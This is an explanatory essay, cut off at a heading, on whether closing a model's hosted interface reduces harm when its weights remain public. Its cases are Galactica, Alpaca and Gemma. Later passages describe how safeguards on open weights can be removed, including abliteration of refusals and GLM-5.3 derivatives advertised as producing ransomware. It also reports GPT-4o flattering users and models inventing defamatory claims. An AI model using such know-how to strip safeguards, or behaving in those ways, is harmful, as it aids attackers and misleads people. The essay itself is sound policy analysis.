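# Withdrawing an AI model's public interface while its weights stay available: does it reduce harm?

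## What is withdrawn and what stays available

In an interface withdrawal, a developer closes its own website or app for an AI model but leaves the model free to download. Anyone with a copy can still run it. Researchers and developers disagree about how much harm this prevents.

The best-known case is Galactica, a language model that Meta released on 15 November 2022. Meta trained it on 106 billion tokens, or word fragments, of scientific material, including papers, textbooks and encyclopedias. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Galactica* as a model for "automatically organizing science" and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 by 68.2% to 49.0% on a test of recalling equations. Meta also opened a public demo, a web page where visitors could enter a topic and get a literature summary or an encyclopedia-style article. The demo stayed online until 17 November.

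Scientists who tried Galactica objected most to false text that read like science, some of which attributed nonexistent papers to real authors. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that the output "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", according to VICE's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, asked it about their own fields and found that it used the right vocabulary but confused related algorithms with one another. They argued that an explanation is useless if the reader must already be an expert to check it. They also worried about deliberate misuse, such as fraudsters mass-producing fake papers and submitting them to overworked peer reviewers.

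Some of the complaints concerned the web page more than the model. The computer scientist Willie Agnew found that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, apparently because of an automatic filter. Omar Sanseviero (2022), in *Thread by @osanseviero*, praised Meta for publishing the model and letting a wide audience probe it. He faulted the demo for making its output look like real papers and for giving users no way to flag errors. Closing the page removed those faults, but every downloaded copy of the model still tended to invent references.

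In its official statement, Papers with Code, the Meta team behind Galactica, said it had "paused the demo for now" and that the models were "available for researchers who want to learn more about the work". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was less diplomatic: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also defended the project. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported that he compared Galactica to a driving assistant in a car. Andrew Ng's newsletter letter *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* relayed his argument that the misuse people feared from language models had largely not happened.

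### Who could still get Galactica

Accounts of that statement conflict. In *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the news site Voicebot reported that only researchers who asked for the models could have them. On 29 November, Snoswell and Burgess noted that anyone could still use the code.

The project's pages support Snoswell and Burgess's account. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, keeps a copy of the project's README, the instructions on its front page, from a repository last changed in March 2023. The README has an install command, a list of five model sizes and a link to the files for all of them on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It has no application form. An earlier README survives in another user's copy of the Papers with Code repository. It has the same install commands, and its opening differs only in directing readers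 to galactica.org for a demo rather than for "more information".

The page for the largest version, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, has a licence that forbids commercial use, but people can download the model without Meta's approval. In July 2026 the page still showed 701 downloads over the previous month. LeCun later described Galactica as a model Meta had made "available to everyone", as quoted in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023). "Available for researchers" seems to have described Meta's intended audience rather than a restriction on who could download the model.

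Meta removed the easy way to use Galactica and left the harder one. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) call a model available if its developer has released it, and accessible to a particular person if that person has the hardware, skill and software to use it. The pause didn't change Galactica's availability, but it reduced its accessibility, severely for most people.

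### Weights, hosting and control

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. Galactica's smallest version has 125 million weights and its largest has 120 billion. To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory and uses them to calculate a response to the user's text, one fragment at a time. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can do this. A model is called open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if the developer withholds the training data and code.

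Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a hosted interface, which is a website or app that sends their words to a model running on someone else's computers. Programmers more often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the hosted model and receive replies. A company might use an API to build a homework helper without owning any AI hardware.

Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on owned or rented hardware. With Galactica, this took one install command and about three lines of code on a large enough machine. According to the README, the model was not trained to follow instructions, so users had to learn its prompt formats, such as beginning a request with "Title:" to get a paper. A third-party host runs an open-weight model for users, so they don't have to set it up themselves. Galactica was available this way too. In May 2023, six months after Meta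 paused its demo, Microsoft's Azure catalogue carried an updated listing for the smallest version, Hugging Face's *facebook-galactica-125m*, with a sample request for generating text.

These routes differ in who can intervene when something goes wrong:

| Route | Who runs the model | Who can filter, log and ban | Who can update it or shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website or app | Developer | Developer | Developer |
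| Developer's API | Developer | Developer, plus the customer within its own product | Developer |
| Third-party host | The host | The host, for its own users | The host, for its own service |
| Self-hosting | The user | The user | The user |

Filters are usually separate programs that check requests before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user. Logs record who asked for what, so that staff can spot patterns of abuse and close accounts. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, adds rate limits to these controls, which slow bulk misuse by capping how much one user can generate. The model's developer can use the same controls over an API but has less information about users, because the requests come through an app, such as a homework helper, and the developer may know little about the pupil using it.

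All these powers depend on the request passing through the developer's computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses each of these powers "with respect to that copy". A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who hosts the model can trivially switch the filter off. Galactica's crude search filter was part of the demo, so when Meta closed the demo, it lost the only place where it could have improved that filter.

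### What a developer can remove, and in what order

The consumer page is the easiest thing to close, and the developer can do it in minutes. Closing it stops people who have only a browser from using the model. Meta closed only this page when it withdrew Galactica.

Closing the API cuts off programmers and every product they have built on it, including products whose users have done nothing wrong, so model developers have reason to treat it separately from the public page. In 2025, for example, Google closed one hosted route to Gemma and kept another open.

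A developer can go further by delisting the weights, which means removing them from the official download page. This makes new copies harder to find. It also breaks software that fetches the weights by name from that page, as Galactica's own sample code does, until someone changes the address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, treats removal by platforms such as Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still get a copy if someone has stored the model or uploaded it elsewhere.

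The last category is copies held by other people, which the developer can't remove without others' help. It can ask a platform to take down a re-upload or invoke the licence against a company that hosts the model. But it first has to find the copy, which may have a new name and format, and nobody has a list of the copies on private disks. For example, the Hugging Face user jacobthebanana converted the 6.7-billion-parameter version of Galactica for a different software library and uploaded the result to a separate page, *galactica-6.7b*. That conversion would remain if Meta deleted its own page.

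The developer can reverse its own removals by reopening a page, restoring an API or putting the weights back up, but it cannot reverse the original release. A downloaded model is a set of ordinary files that people can copy exactly and run offline, so the developer cannot switch it off. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could release corrected weights, but they would help only the people who chose to install them.

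Partial secrecy also has a poor record. Meta required researchers to fill in a form to get its next major model, Llama, but within about a week of the release in February 2023 someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer that wants to be able to close a model entirely has to decide that before anyone outside has the weights.

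### Why developers withdraw an interface

Developers may close an interface to prevent harm, protect their reputation, limit their legal exposure or stop paying for the computers that run it. The motive matters when judging the result, because a withdrawal can fully achieve the developer's aim but do little about the harm that outsiders care about, or reduce that harm without achieving the aim.

Meta's people gave more than one account of why the company withdrew the Galactica demo. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat a year later that it took the demo down "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". That motive concerns only one kind of harm, to honest users who trusted the output too much. LeCun's remarks suggest that Meta was reacting to the criticism itself. When someone asked him why Llama came with a form, he replied that after Galactica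 people "threw vitriol at our face". Both accounts may well be true, but testing whether the withdrawal worked takes different evidence for each. If Meta wanted to end a bad week of press, the withdrawal worked once nobody could make new embarrassing examples on a Meta website. To know whether fewer people were misled, we would need to know how many had been relying on the demo and what they used afterwards, and none of the public statements address that.

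Withdrawing the public interface can reduce a company's legal exposure without reducing harm. A company that hosts a model produces any offending text on its own machines and displays it under its own name. If a stranger produces the same text from downloaded weights, the link to the company is weaker, though not necessarily absent. Solaiman describes accountability for harm from AI systems as unclear in general. A company's lawyers could reasonably favour closing the page even if they expected every user to carry on elsewhere.

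The developer of a hosted service also pays for hardware, electricity and maintenance, and pays more as the service becomes popular. Users who host the model themselves pay those bills instead. A research group may close a demo because its grant has run out, in which case any change in harm is a side effect. Developers can also have more than one motive. Stanford researchers cited both hosting costs and inadequate filters when they closed their Alpaca demo in 2023.

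### Accidental, casual and determined harm

Closing a web page affects people differently depending on what they wanted from it, and Galactica's critics had several kinds of people in mind.

Accidental harm comes from users who don't intend any, such as a student who asks for a summary, receives a false one and believes it. *Incident 399*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the Galactica affair, is listed under false or misleading information, with the intent marked as unintentional. The interface contributes much of this kind of harm because it brings in people with no technical background and presents the output in a form they trust. Someone who only wanted a summary has little reason to look for the weights once the interface is withdrawn, but may well ask another chatbot the same question.

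Casual misusers deliberately seek something offensive or dishonest, but they want it within a few minutes and with little effort. Snoswell and Burgess reproduced Galactica papers on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass, which a prankster could have made with only a text box. Solaiman and colleagues similarly note that a good interface lowers the barrier for malicious users with little computer literacy, as it does for everyone else. LeCun said this kind of misuse had become impossible, which was true of Meta's page but may not be true of other pages.

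Determined misuse comes from people who keep pursuing their purpose after losing a convenient tool, such as those running a business that sells fraudulent papers. They will spend money and time, look for another host, or download the weights and retrain them to remove the model's refusals. They may not be skilled, however. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort potential misusers of an open-weight model into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's own. They stress that the tiers interact. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the modified version, called a derivative, which a determined person with no particular skill can then download.

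## The case for closing the interface

People who defend closing a model's interface argue that a web page brings the model to many people who would never have used it otherwise, while downloadable files mostly serve people with technical skill. Stanford researchers set out much of this reasoning in March 2023, when they released a small chatbot called Alpaca. They closed its public demo eight days later.

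### Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford team's attempt to give academics a cheap model that followed instructions about as well as commercial ones. The team started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, the Meta model that had just leaked. For less than $500, they had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 example instructions with answers. Training Llama on these examples took three hours on eight rented processors and cost less than $100. Five team members then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

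Alpaca also made things up, apparently more often than the OpenAI model. It named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the city lost that status in 1974. It could also write fluent misinformation. Its developers said they had not designed adequate safety measures and that Alpaca was "not ready to be deployed for general use".

The developers assessed each planned release and saw more risk in the demo than in the weights, which may seem backwards. They judged that the data, the training code and even the weights would add "minimal further risk", because the recipe was simple and they were publishing it anyway. The demo, however, could spread harmful content more widely and lower the barrier to spam, fraud and disinformation.

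The case for closing the interface is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Someone with the skill to run Alpaca's weights could probably have followed the recipe for under $600, so the weights added little to what that person could already do. By contrast, the web page gave the model to people who could neither run the weights nor follow the recipe.

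The low estimate for the weights doesn't apply to every model. It took the decision to publish the recipe as given, though Alpaca's developers admitted that publishing it would also help bad actors. It also depended on Llama, a much more expensive model that someone else had trained. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the developers, said that much of Alpaca's performance came from Llama, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). A company that trains a large model from scratch, as Meta did with Galactica, can't claim that outsiders could have made it for $600, but it can still argue that its web page does separate harm once the weights are out.

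The team closed the demo on 21 March. In its notice, the team said that the demo had mostly achieved its goal of making the research accessible, and cited "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". AI Business' *That Was Fast* and Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* also blamed the model's false answers, which the team didn't mention in the notice. A better filter would not have fixed those. The demo's filter used an OpenAI service that looked for content OpenAI's policies defined as harmful, so it would not have caught a wrong answer about Tanzania. Closing the page dealt with both harmful content and false answers, at least on Stanford's site.

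### What was public when the demo closed

Stanford had not yet published Alpaca's weights when the demo closed, though people often cite Alpaca as a model whose weights were already public by then. On 21 March the training data, the code that generated it and the training code were public. The team intended to release the weights too but was waiting for guidance from Meta, whose licence covered Llama.

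Hashimoto's research group released Alpaca's weights on 13 April, according to the upload history of its download page, Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). The release was a difference file, which records how Alpaca's weights differ from Llama's and is useless alone. According to the instructions in Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, users need to convert Meta's Llama weights to the right format, download the difference file and run a short program that combines the two.

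| Period in 2023 | Demo | Training data and code | Weights from Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 21 March | Open | Public | Unpublished |
| 21 March to 13 April | Closed | Public | Unpublished |
| From 13 April | Closed | Public | Difference file, usable only with Llama's weights |

Strictly, Alpaca became a case of interface withdrawal only in mid-April. In the three weeks before that, anyone who wanted the model had to train it. This was cheaper than the well-known $600 figure suggests, because most of that money had paid for the data, which Stanford was now giving away. Training still required under $100 of rented computing and a copy of Llama. Meta granted access to Llama case by case, though the leaked copy was also in circulation. The material has stayed up since, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Stanford Alpaca* entry still points to the 52,000 examples on GitHub, the code-sharing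 site.

By 2 April, more than 2,400 GitHub users had copied Alpaca's code, The Stanford Daily reported. One of the projects that followed was Alpaca-LoRA, by Eric J. Wang, a recent Stanford graduate. It could run on a Raspberry Pi, a small $55 computer. It also had a live demo on Hugging Face, so within two weeks of the closure, someone with only a browser could again chat with a model closely related to Alpaca.

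This weakens the case for closing the demo but doesn't refute it. The original page had Stanford's name and press coverage, and a visitor had to know about Alpaca-LoRA to look for it. It is unknown how many of the original visitors looked for it, and therefore how much exposure the closure prevented. The episode does show that other people may put up a public page for a popular model within days of the developer.

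### Release and access

Closing the interface could matter even while the weights stay up, because a model can be available without being easily accessible. Solaiman and colleagues divide access into three axes: resourcing, technical usability and utility.

Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a model, which range from an ordinary personal computer for small models to hundreds of thousands of dollars of equipment for the largest. The developer of a free demo pays these costs for every visitor, including those who mean harm. Solaiman and colleagues note that the cost of producing output in bulk can discourage malicious users, and a free demo removes that cost.

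Technical usability covers the software and skill needed to turn a model's files into something a person can use. Without an interface or API, somebody has to set up a software environment and configure the model. Solaiman and colleagues cite malicious users whom easy interfaces have helped, including attackers who consulted popular chatbots while planning terrorist attacks and people who used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code. They also describe apps that add a simple interface to an image generator so that users can make fake sexual images of real people. Minors have been both users and victims of these apps.

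Utility is how well a model suits what a person wants to do. It depends on which languages the model handles, whether it accepts images, how long its answers can be, and how well its developer has documented it. A model that writes only short English text is of little use to someone planning a disinformation campaign in Amharic, even if it is easy to access.

Closing an interface leaves the model as capable as before, so its utility doesn't change. The closure affects resourcing, because users must now pay to run the model, and technical usability, because they lose the one part that required no skill. The effect is therefore greatest for a large model that has no other host and smallest for one that runs on a laptop with a free, ready-made chat program. Solaiman and colleagues point out that such programs exist and that malicious users can get them as easily as anyone else.

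The examples Solaiman and colleagues give are better evidence that interfaces matter than that withdrawing one reduces harm. ChatGPT and Bard were closed models, so users had no weights to use instead. Other people built the interfaces in the fake-image apps, so a developer closing its own page would not have affected those apps. Solaiman and colleagues don't recommend withdrawal, and they give equal space to the benefits of interfaces, such as letting experts in other fields use AI without programming.

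Professionals who deal with online abuse also describe ease of use as a large part of the problem. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, election integrity, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Participants in every field thought generative AI helped attackers as well as defenders, and the study reports that it lowers the barrier to making harmful content such as deepfakes. These expert judgements about generative AI as a whole make it plausible that removing an easy tool would help, but they don't measure what happens when one such tool closes and others stay open.

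### The argument from friction

The case for withdrawal is that it prevents some harm and has few drawbacks, even if it doesn't hinder determined misusers at all. Nearly everyone who uses a model does so through a page that somebody else hosts. If that page closes, most of the people who would have been misled by a bad model's output, and many who would have misused it on a whim, won't install the model themselves. Researchers, who have the best reason to use it, can still work from the weights. The developer can close the page at once and reopen it if closing it was a mistake.

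The claim that the general public reaches models through hosted products is well supported. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) covers seven products, from ChatGPT, which 44% of adults use, to Character.ai, which 3% use. The companies that offer these seven products also host them, so the survey can't show how many people run a model themselves.

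SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of developers who are adding AI features to their applications use open models. Running a model without its public interface takes work that stops most of the public but is routine for these developers, and only one of them needs to build a new page for a misuser to regain access.

People are unlikely to go looking for a model's weights when its interface closes, given what they use chatbots for. In a poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 58% of AI users said they had used AI in the past week to look up information, compared with 32% for writing help and 18% for technical tasks. A search engine or another chatbot will serve most of them just as well.

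Closing the interface can reduce accidental harm even if every user moves elsewhere, provided that the alternatives are more accurate. In 2023 the alternatives to Alpaca probably were, since its developers thought it made things up more than an OpenAI model did. A developer whose model is about as reliable as its competitors can't count on the same benefit.

A formal model helps show why casual misuse is harder to judge. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compares what different groups gain when a developer publishes an AI model's weights. Each group finds an adequate substitute at some rate λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the AI model is worth q to a group, publication adds q × e^(−λt) to the value the group could otherwise expect to have by then. Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who can steal, copy or buy their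 way to something similar, so publication adds about 39% of q for them after one year. For opportunistic attackers, who rely on easy access, Commey suggests a λ close to zero, so publication adds almost all of q.

These rates are assumptions, and Commey writes about publishing weights, not closing web pages, but the same reasoning applies. Closing a page denies a group only what it can't quickly replace. Determined misusers can use the downloaded weights instead, so they lose little more than time. Casual misusers won't do that, but they can try another free chatbot within a minute. They lose something only if the other chatbots refuse what the closed one allowed. Defenders of withdrawal therefore have to show that the closed page was unusually permissive as well as easy to use. The Stanford team's admission about its filters suggests that Alpaca's page may have been unusually permissive.

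Researchers may not miss a demo much. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) explains that weights allow work that even an API doesn't, such as developing new ways to retrain a model. The Alpaca team likewise wanted academics to run controlled experiments, which need the data and code more than a chat page. But closing the demo still meant losing public testing. The team had opened it partly because public use "can expose unexpected capabilities and failures", and had asked visitors to flag them. A historian or nurse who could have spotted a false answer in the demo may not be able to run the weights.

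Reversibility matters most when a developer discovers a problem after release and doesn't yet know how serious it is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers can neither recall nor monitor copies of open-weight models. The developer can still close the interface the same day and investigate. If the concern proves unfounded, users lose only a few days of access. Reversibility is therefore a good reason to close the interface quickly under uncertainty, but a weaker reason to keep it closed, because by then the developer should know more about the interface's effects.

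### Safeguards that anyone can remove

The Alpaca demo had a content filter and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text that would let others detect, with some probability, that Alpaca had written it. Taori and colleagues themselves acknowledged that people could get around both once the weights were released, or by training a similar model. If that makes the safeguards pointless, it seems to make closing the demo pointless too, since people could get around the closure in the same way.

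In reply, Taori and colleagues said they hoped that installing the safeguards anyway would improve common practice and eventually lead to shared norms for deploying such models responsibly. They accepted that the safeguards wouldn't contain Alpaca and valued them partly as an example to other developers. Ten months earlier, Percy Liang, who also worked on Alpaca, had argued with Stanford colleagues that AI developers lacked shared norms for release and shouldn't each invent their own. Liang and colleagues proposed a review board to develop these norms. Researchers would apply for access to a model, at least three reviewers would assess each application, and the developer would make the final decision. Access would widen in stages, with a safety standard to meet before the general public could use the model.

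That proposal covered research access and explicitly excluded deployment to ordinary users, so the Alpaca team was extending it by applying the idea to a public demo. In the team's view, a group that hosts a model should filter it, make its output traceable and close the page if the filter doesn't work. Such a norm could influence people the original developer can't control, including third-party hosts. If respected laboratories left demos online after their filters failed because the weights were public anyway, other hosts would have less reason to use filters.

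There is some evidence of how far such norms have spread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding that the number of companies with published safety frameworks for their most advanced models more than doubled in 2025, and that more developers test models before release and open access in stages. It also notes that users can still strip a model's built-in safeguards with very little computing power. This doesn't show that Alpaca's example changed anyone's behaviour, and the norms that have spread mostly concern what developers do before a release. The argument from norms is a reason to expect benefits from later models and other hosts, but it can't show that closing the Alpaca demo reduced harm from Alpaca.

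A more direct answer to the objection, which the Stanford team didn't give, is that a safeguard an expert can remove may still stop someone who isn't an expert. Commey's welfare model assumes that removable safeguards do nothing against sophisticated adversaries but cut opportunistic misuse by a fraction δ. They also reduce the AI model's usefulness to legitimate users by a fraction f. Closing an interface works in a similar way but with a larger f, because it shuts out legitimate users too. Whether closing it is worthwhile depends on both fractions. Commey recommends that developers measure them separately, but the Stanford team published no figures for either.

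## The case that nothing is contained while copies circulate

Critics argue that withdrawing a model's public interface affects only the copy on the developer's own computers. Other copies still work, and other people can offer them to the public. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican US senator from Tennessee, made this argument to Google in November 2025, after the company's open-weight model Gemma generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against her. If she is right, withdrawing the interface achieves little unless the developer also takes down the weights, and perhaps little even then.

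### Google removes Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is a family of small models that Google built for programmers and researchers. One version has only 270 million parameters, or weights. VentureBeat says the models are best suited to quick apps that can run on phones and laptops. In October 2025 people could download Gemma, send it requests through Google's API, or type questions into AI Studio, a Google website for trying its models.

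The dispute began on 29 October at a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee. Blackburn told Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, that Gemma had produced a false story that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that she had publicly defended him. Erickson replied that such "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce, were a known issue and that Google was "working hard to mitigate them".

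The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a second false story, this one about herself. Asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had answered that a state trooper accused her of non-consensual acts during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate. Blackburn wrote that there was no such accusation or trooper, and that she ran in 1998. Gemma had also provided links to supposedly supporting news articles, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories. She asked Google how this had happened and what it would do to stop it, and repeated what she had told Erickson: "Shut it down until you can control it."

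Blackburn published the letter on Friday 31 October. Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* that within hours Google announced it was taking Gemma out of AI Studio. Google's statement, which TheFly reproduced, didn't mention Blackburn. It described AI Studio as a tool for developers, said users had to attest that they were developers, and cited reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there. Google wrote that it "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model" and was ending access "to prevent this confusion". Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and copies of the weights stayed in use.

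### Copies and readers

Google also replied to Blackburn, and on 21 November she released her response. The press release *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) quotes it at length. By her account, Google said that all language models hallucinate and that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. She rejected both points. She wrote that developers had already put the same weights into "hundreds of downstream applications and interactive tools", so the model "has not been contained".

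She was right about the copies, because Google could not switch off a downloaded Gemma, just as Meta could not switch off a downloaded Galactica. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. The number of people is probably lower, because download counters usually count downloads, and one developer's software may download the same model many times. Even a small fraction of 200 million would be far more copies than Google could trace.

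It is less clear that those copies mislead the public as AI Studio did. A false story about a senator does harm when a reader believes it or passes it on to someone who does. With a downloaded copy, that can happen only after someone has set up the model and asked it about her. A developer who uses Gemma to sort customer emails will probably never ask. AI Studio let any visitor who ticked the right box ask the question on the website of a company that people associate with looking things up.

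Some downstream apps are chat pages too, and Blackburn's argument is much stronger for those. A user could receive the same false story without knowing that it came from Gemma, or that Google considers Gemma unsuitable for factual questions. Removing Gemma from AI Studio doesn't protect that user. The harm that remains after the removal therefore depends on how many of the apps answer open questions about real people and how many people use those apps. Blackburn gave a rough number of apps but didn't say what they do.

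Google cited reports of non-developers using Gemma but gave no number, and neither side identified anyone who had believed the story about Blackburn. VentureBeat noted that AI Studio was friendlier to beginners than Vertex AI, Google's other site for developers, which explains how people outside Google's intended audience could end up on AI Studio. Closing the page therefore plausibly prevented some accidental harm, but nobody can say how much without a count of those visitors.

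Blackburn could have pressed Google harder on its API, where Google left Gemma available. She complained about platforms that Google does not control, but Google controls the API and could refuse requests about named people, filter the answers or require customers to label Gemma's output as unreliable. These measures would not affect downloaded copies, but they would affect some of the apps that worried Blackburn.

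She also wrote in her letter that Gemini, Google's main consumer chatbot, did not invent an allegation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the falsehood and had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards. But it also supports Google's decision to withdraw Gemma from AI Studio, because it suggests that someone who found Gemma gone and asked Gemini about Blackburn instead would get a better answer. In that case the withdrawal helped, even though every copy of Gemma stayed as it was.

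One question put to Gemini is weak evidence for either conclusion, but people have accused other Google-hosted products of the same fault. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that they falsely described him as serving a life sentence, and that Google kept publishing false claims about him until at least late September 2026, long after he complained. No court has yet decided whether his allegations are true. If they are, Google has failed to prevent this kind of error even in a consumer product it fully controls.

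In her second letter, Blackburn widened her demand to "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them." Google could do that to the models it hosts. Taken literally, the demand would shut down Gemini, which had answered her question without inventing a crime, but the downloaded copies of Gemma, which she had just described as uncontained, would keep running.

### Starbuck v. Google

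A court could help settle how much a withdrawal counts legally. Starbuck sued Google for defamation in Delaware on 22 October 2025, nine days before Google announced Gemma's removal from AI Studio. His complaint lists 22 false statements that he attributes to Google's AI products between 14 August and 17 October, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't argue that they are true. On 24 July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026), so it moves to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other.

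The decision is narrow. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Starbuck alleged, for example, that one of Google's AI products had generated a statement that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he couldn't claim the product fabricates information and also rely on its output for this figure. Adams let the figure stand because it might be true, without finding how many people received the statements. Google had also assumed, for this motion, that the output of an AI product can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide that either.

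Two arguments in the case bear on withdrawal, although neither side made them about withdrawal. The first concerns what readers could reasonably believe. Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia in May 2025, in which the court considered whether a reasonable reader, in the circumstances, would have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. That approach supports Google's distinction between a consumer product and a developer tool, because a programmer testing a model has more reason to doubt its output than a member of the public. Adams replied that the Georgia court ruled after discovery, with evidence of which warnings the user saw. She had no such evidence, so she left Google's disclaimers for later.

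The other argument is about what Google did after Starbuck complained. For this motion both sides treated him as a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Starbuck says he wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams found it possible that his letters reached the responsible staff, who could have acted but didn't. A developer that closes an interface promptly after a complaint would have a better answer to that charge. It is less clear what a complaint should oblige a developer to do about copies it can't correct.

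Adams does not mention Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio. The removal came after the last statement on Starbuck's list, so it could not have prevented any of them. She also groups Bard, Gemini and Gemma together as "Google AI" and repeats the complaint's description of Gemma as a chatbot powered by Gemini. Her ruling therefore does not address whether a company is responsible for what other people's copies of its model produce. No court appears to have decided whether withdrawing an interface helps a developer's defence, or whether leaving the weights available weakens it.

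### Taking down the weights as well

Delisting the weights is the obvious way for a developer to try to stop copies from circulating. Microsoft tried this in April 2024 under conditions about as favourable as a developer can expect. Its researchers released WizardLM-2, which they presented as one of the most powerful open models to date, and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, and concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet.

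Google would have had much more trouble containing Gemma, which had been public for far longer than a few hours. WizardLM-2 also attracted people who download new models on the first day, and news of its deletion may have increased interest in the copies. But the episode is evidence only about whether the model survived. 404 Media didn't report how many people used the copies, and they could have had far fewer users than Microsoft's own page would have attracted.

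A platform can also delist a model that its original developer has taken no action against. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. A user called Audnai had uploaded it under a name that described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. The technique draws on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses.

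The removal made little difference to what a would-be attacker could find on the site. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions. In Audnai's own tests, that model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a victim types. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

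Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. That rule is harder to apply to a model that will answer anything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model "into an answering machine". The name of the model that Hugging Face removed made its purpose clear, but the company didn't answer questions about why it removed that model and kept others. If the name was the reason, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a blander one.

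Tests have demonstrated the risk from such models. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. An attacker who wanted the deleted derivative could therefore get something close to it from the same site, or remove GLM-5.3's refusals themselves.

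### Does delisting still reduce reach?

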